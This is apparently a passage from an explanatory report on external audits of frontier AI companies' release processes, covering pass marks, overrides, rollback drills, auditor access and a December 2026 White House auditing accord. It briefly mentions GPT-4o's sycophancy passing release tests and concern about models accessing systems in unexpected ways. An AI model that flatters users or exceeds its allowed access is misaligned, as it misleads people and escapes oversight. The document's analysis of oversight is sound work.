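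The auditor would then check who set the pass marks, when they last changed, and whether the tests have enough tasks to detect a meaningful drop. The auditor would also question a pass mark that someone relaxed the day before a release, or a record with no failures. If the tests wrongly fail 5% of good versions, two or three of 52 good versions should fail by chance, and the probability that none does is only 0.95⁵² ≈ 7%.

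Overrides are releases that went ahead despite a failed test or an objection from staff. For each one, the auditor needs to know who approved it, why, and what happened afterwards. OpenAI's release of HH despite the tone team's doubts would count as an override, as would the release of a version that passed only after several attempts.

Finally, the auditor could ask for a rollback drill, in which engineers return a test group to an earlier version while someone times them. The GPT-4o rollback took about 24 hours. A drill would also show whether the old weights still work with the current scaffold and filters.

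### Why an audit might achieve little

A company can pass an audit of its process and still release a bad model. In April 2025 OpenAI ran its planned tests on GPT-4o, and an auditor who only checked for completed forms might have approved the release. The useful finding would have been that no test measured sycophancy. This is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures. They warn that audits could otherwise become a "checkbox exercise".

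Auditors also need access to company secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. They note that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and possible buyers. But the public would still have to trust the auditors' conclusion without seeing the evidence. This was a problem with METR's October assessment of Anthropic, because the company redacted much of the most informative material.

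Deeper audits take more time from both the company and a small number of experts. If the company pays, it may look for a lenient auditor, so Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and research into other ways to pay. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, and might benefit from more demand for audits. The time and expense still seem reasonable for a frontier developer, especially because one audit of the process covers many updates.

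### Six companies, 31 December

The White House has now set dates for a voluntary version. On 3 December 2026, officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed its AI accord in September. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to do:

| By the end of | What the company does |
|---|---|
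| December 2026 | Sets up its own safety monitoring team, engages an outside auditor, and says how and when it will introduce technical controls on its models |
| January 2027 | Puts minimum standards for these controls into effect, and tries to convene an independent committee of its board to check whether it is keeping to the accord |

The controls are partly a response to models behaving unexpectedly. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the aim of ensuring that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

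This is faster than Illinois, where compulsory audits start in 2028. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and none of the five commitments covers what they may see or publish. A company that hires its auditor on the last day will have a month before the board committee is due to meet. That is enough time for a short first-level audit but not a second-level one, and the committee could meet without any findings from the auditor.
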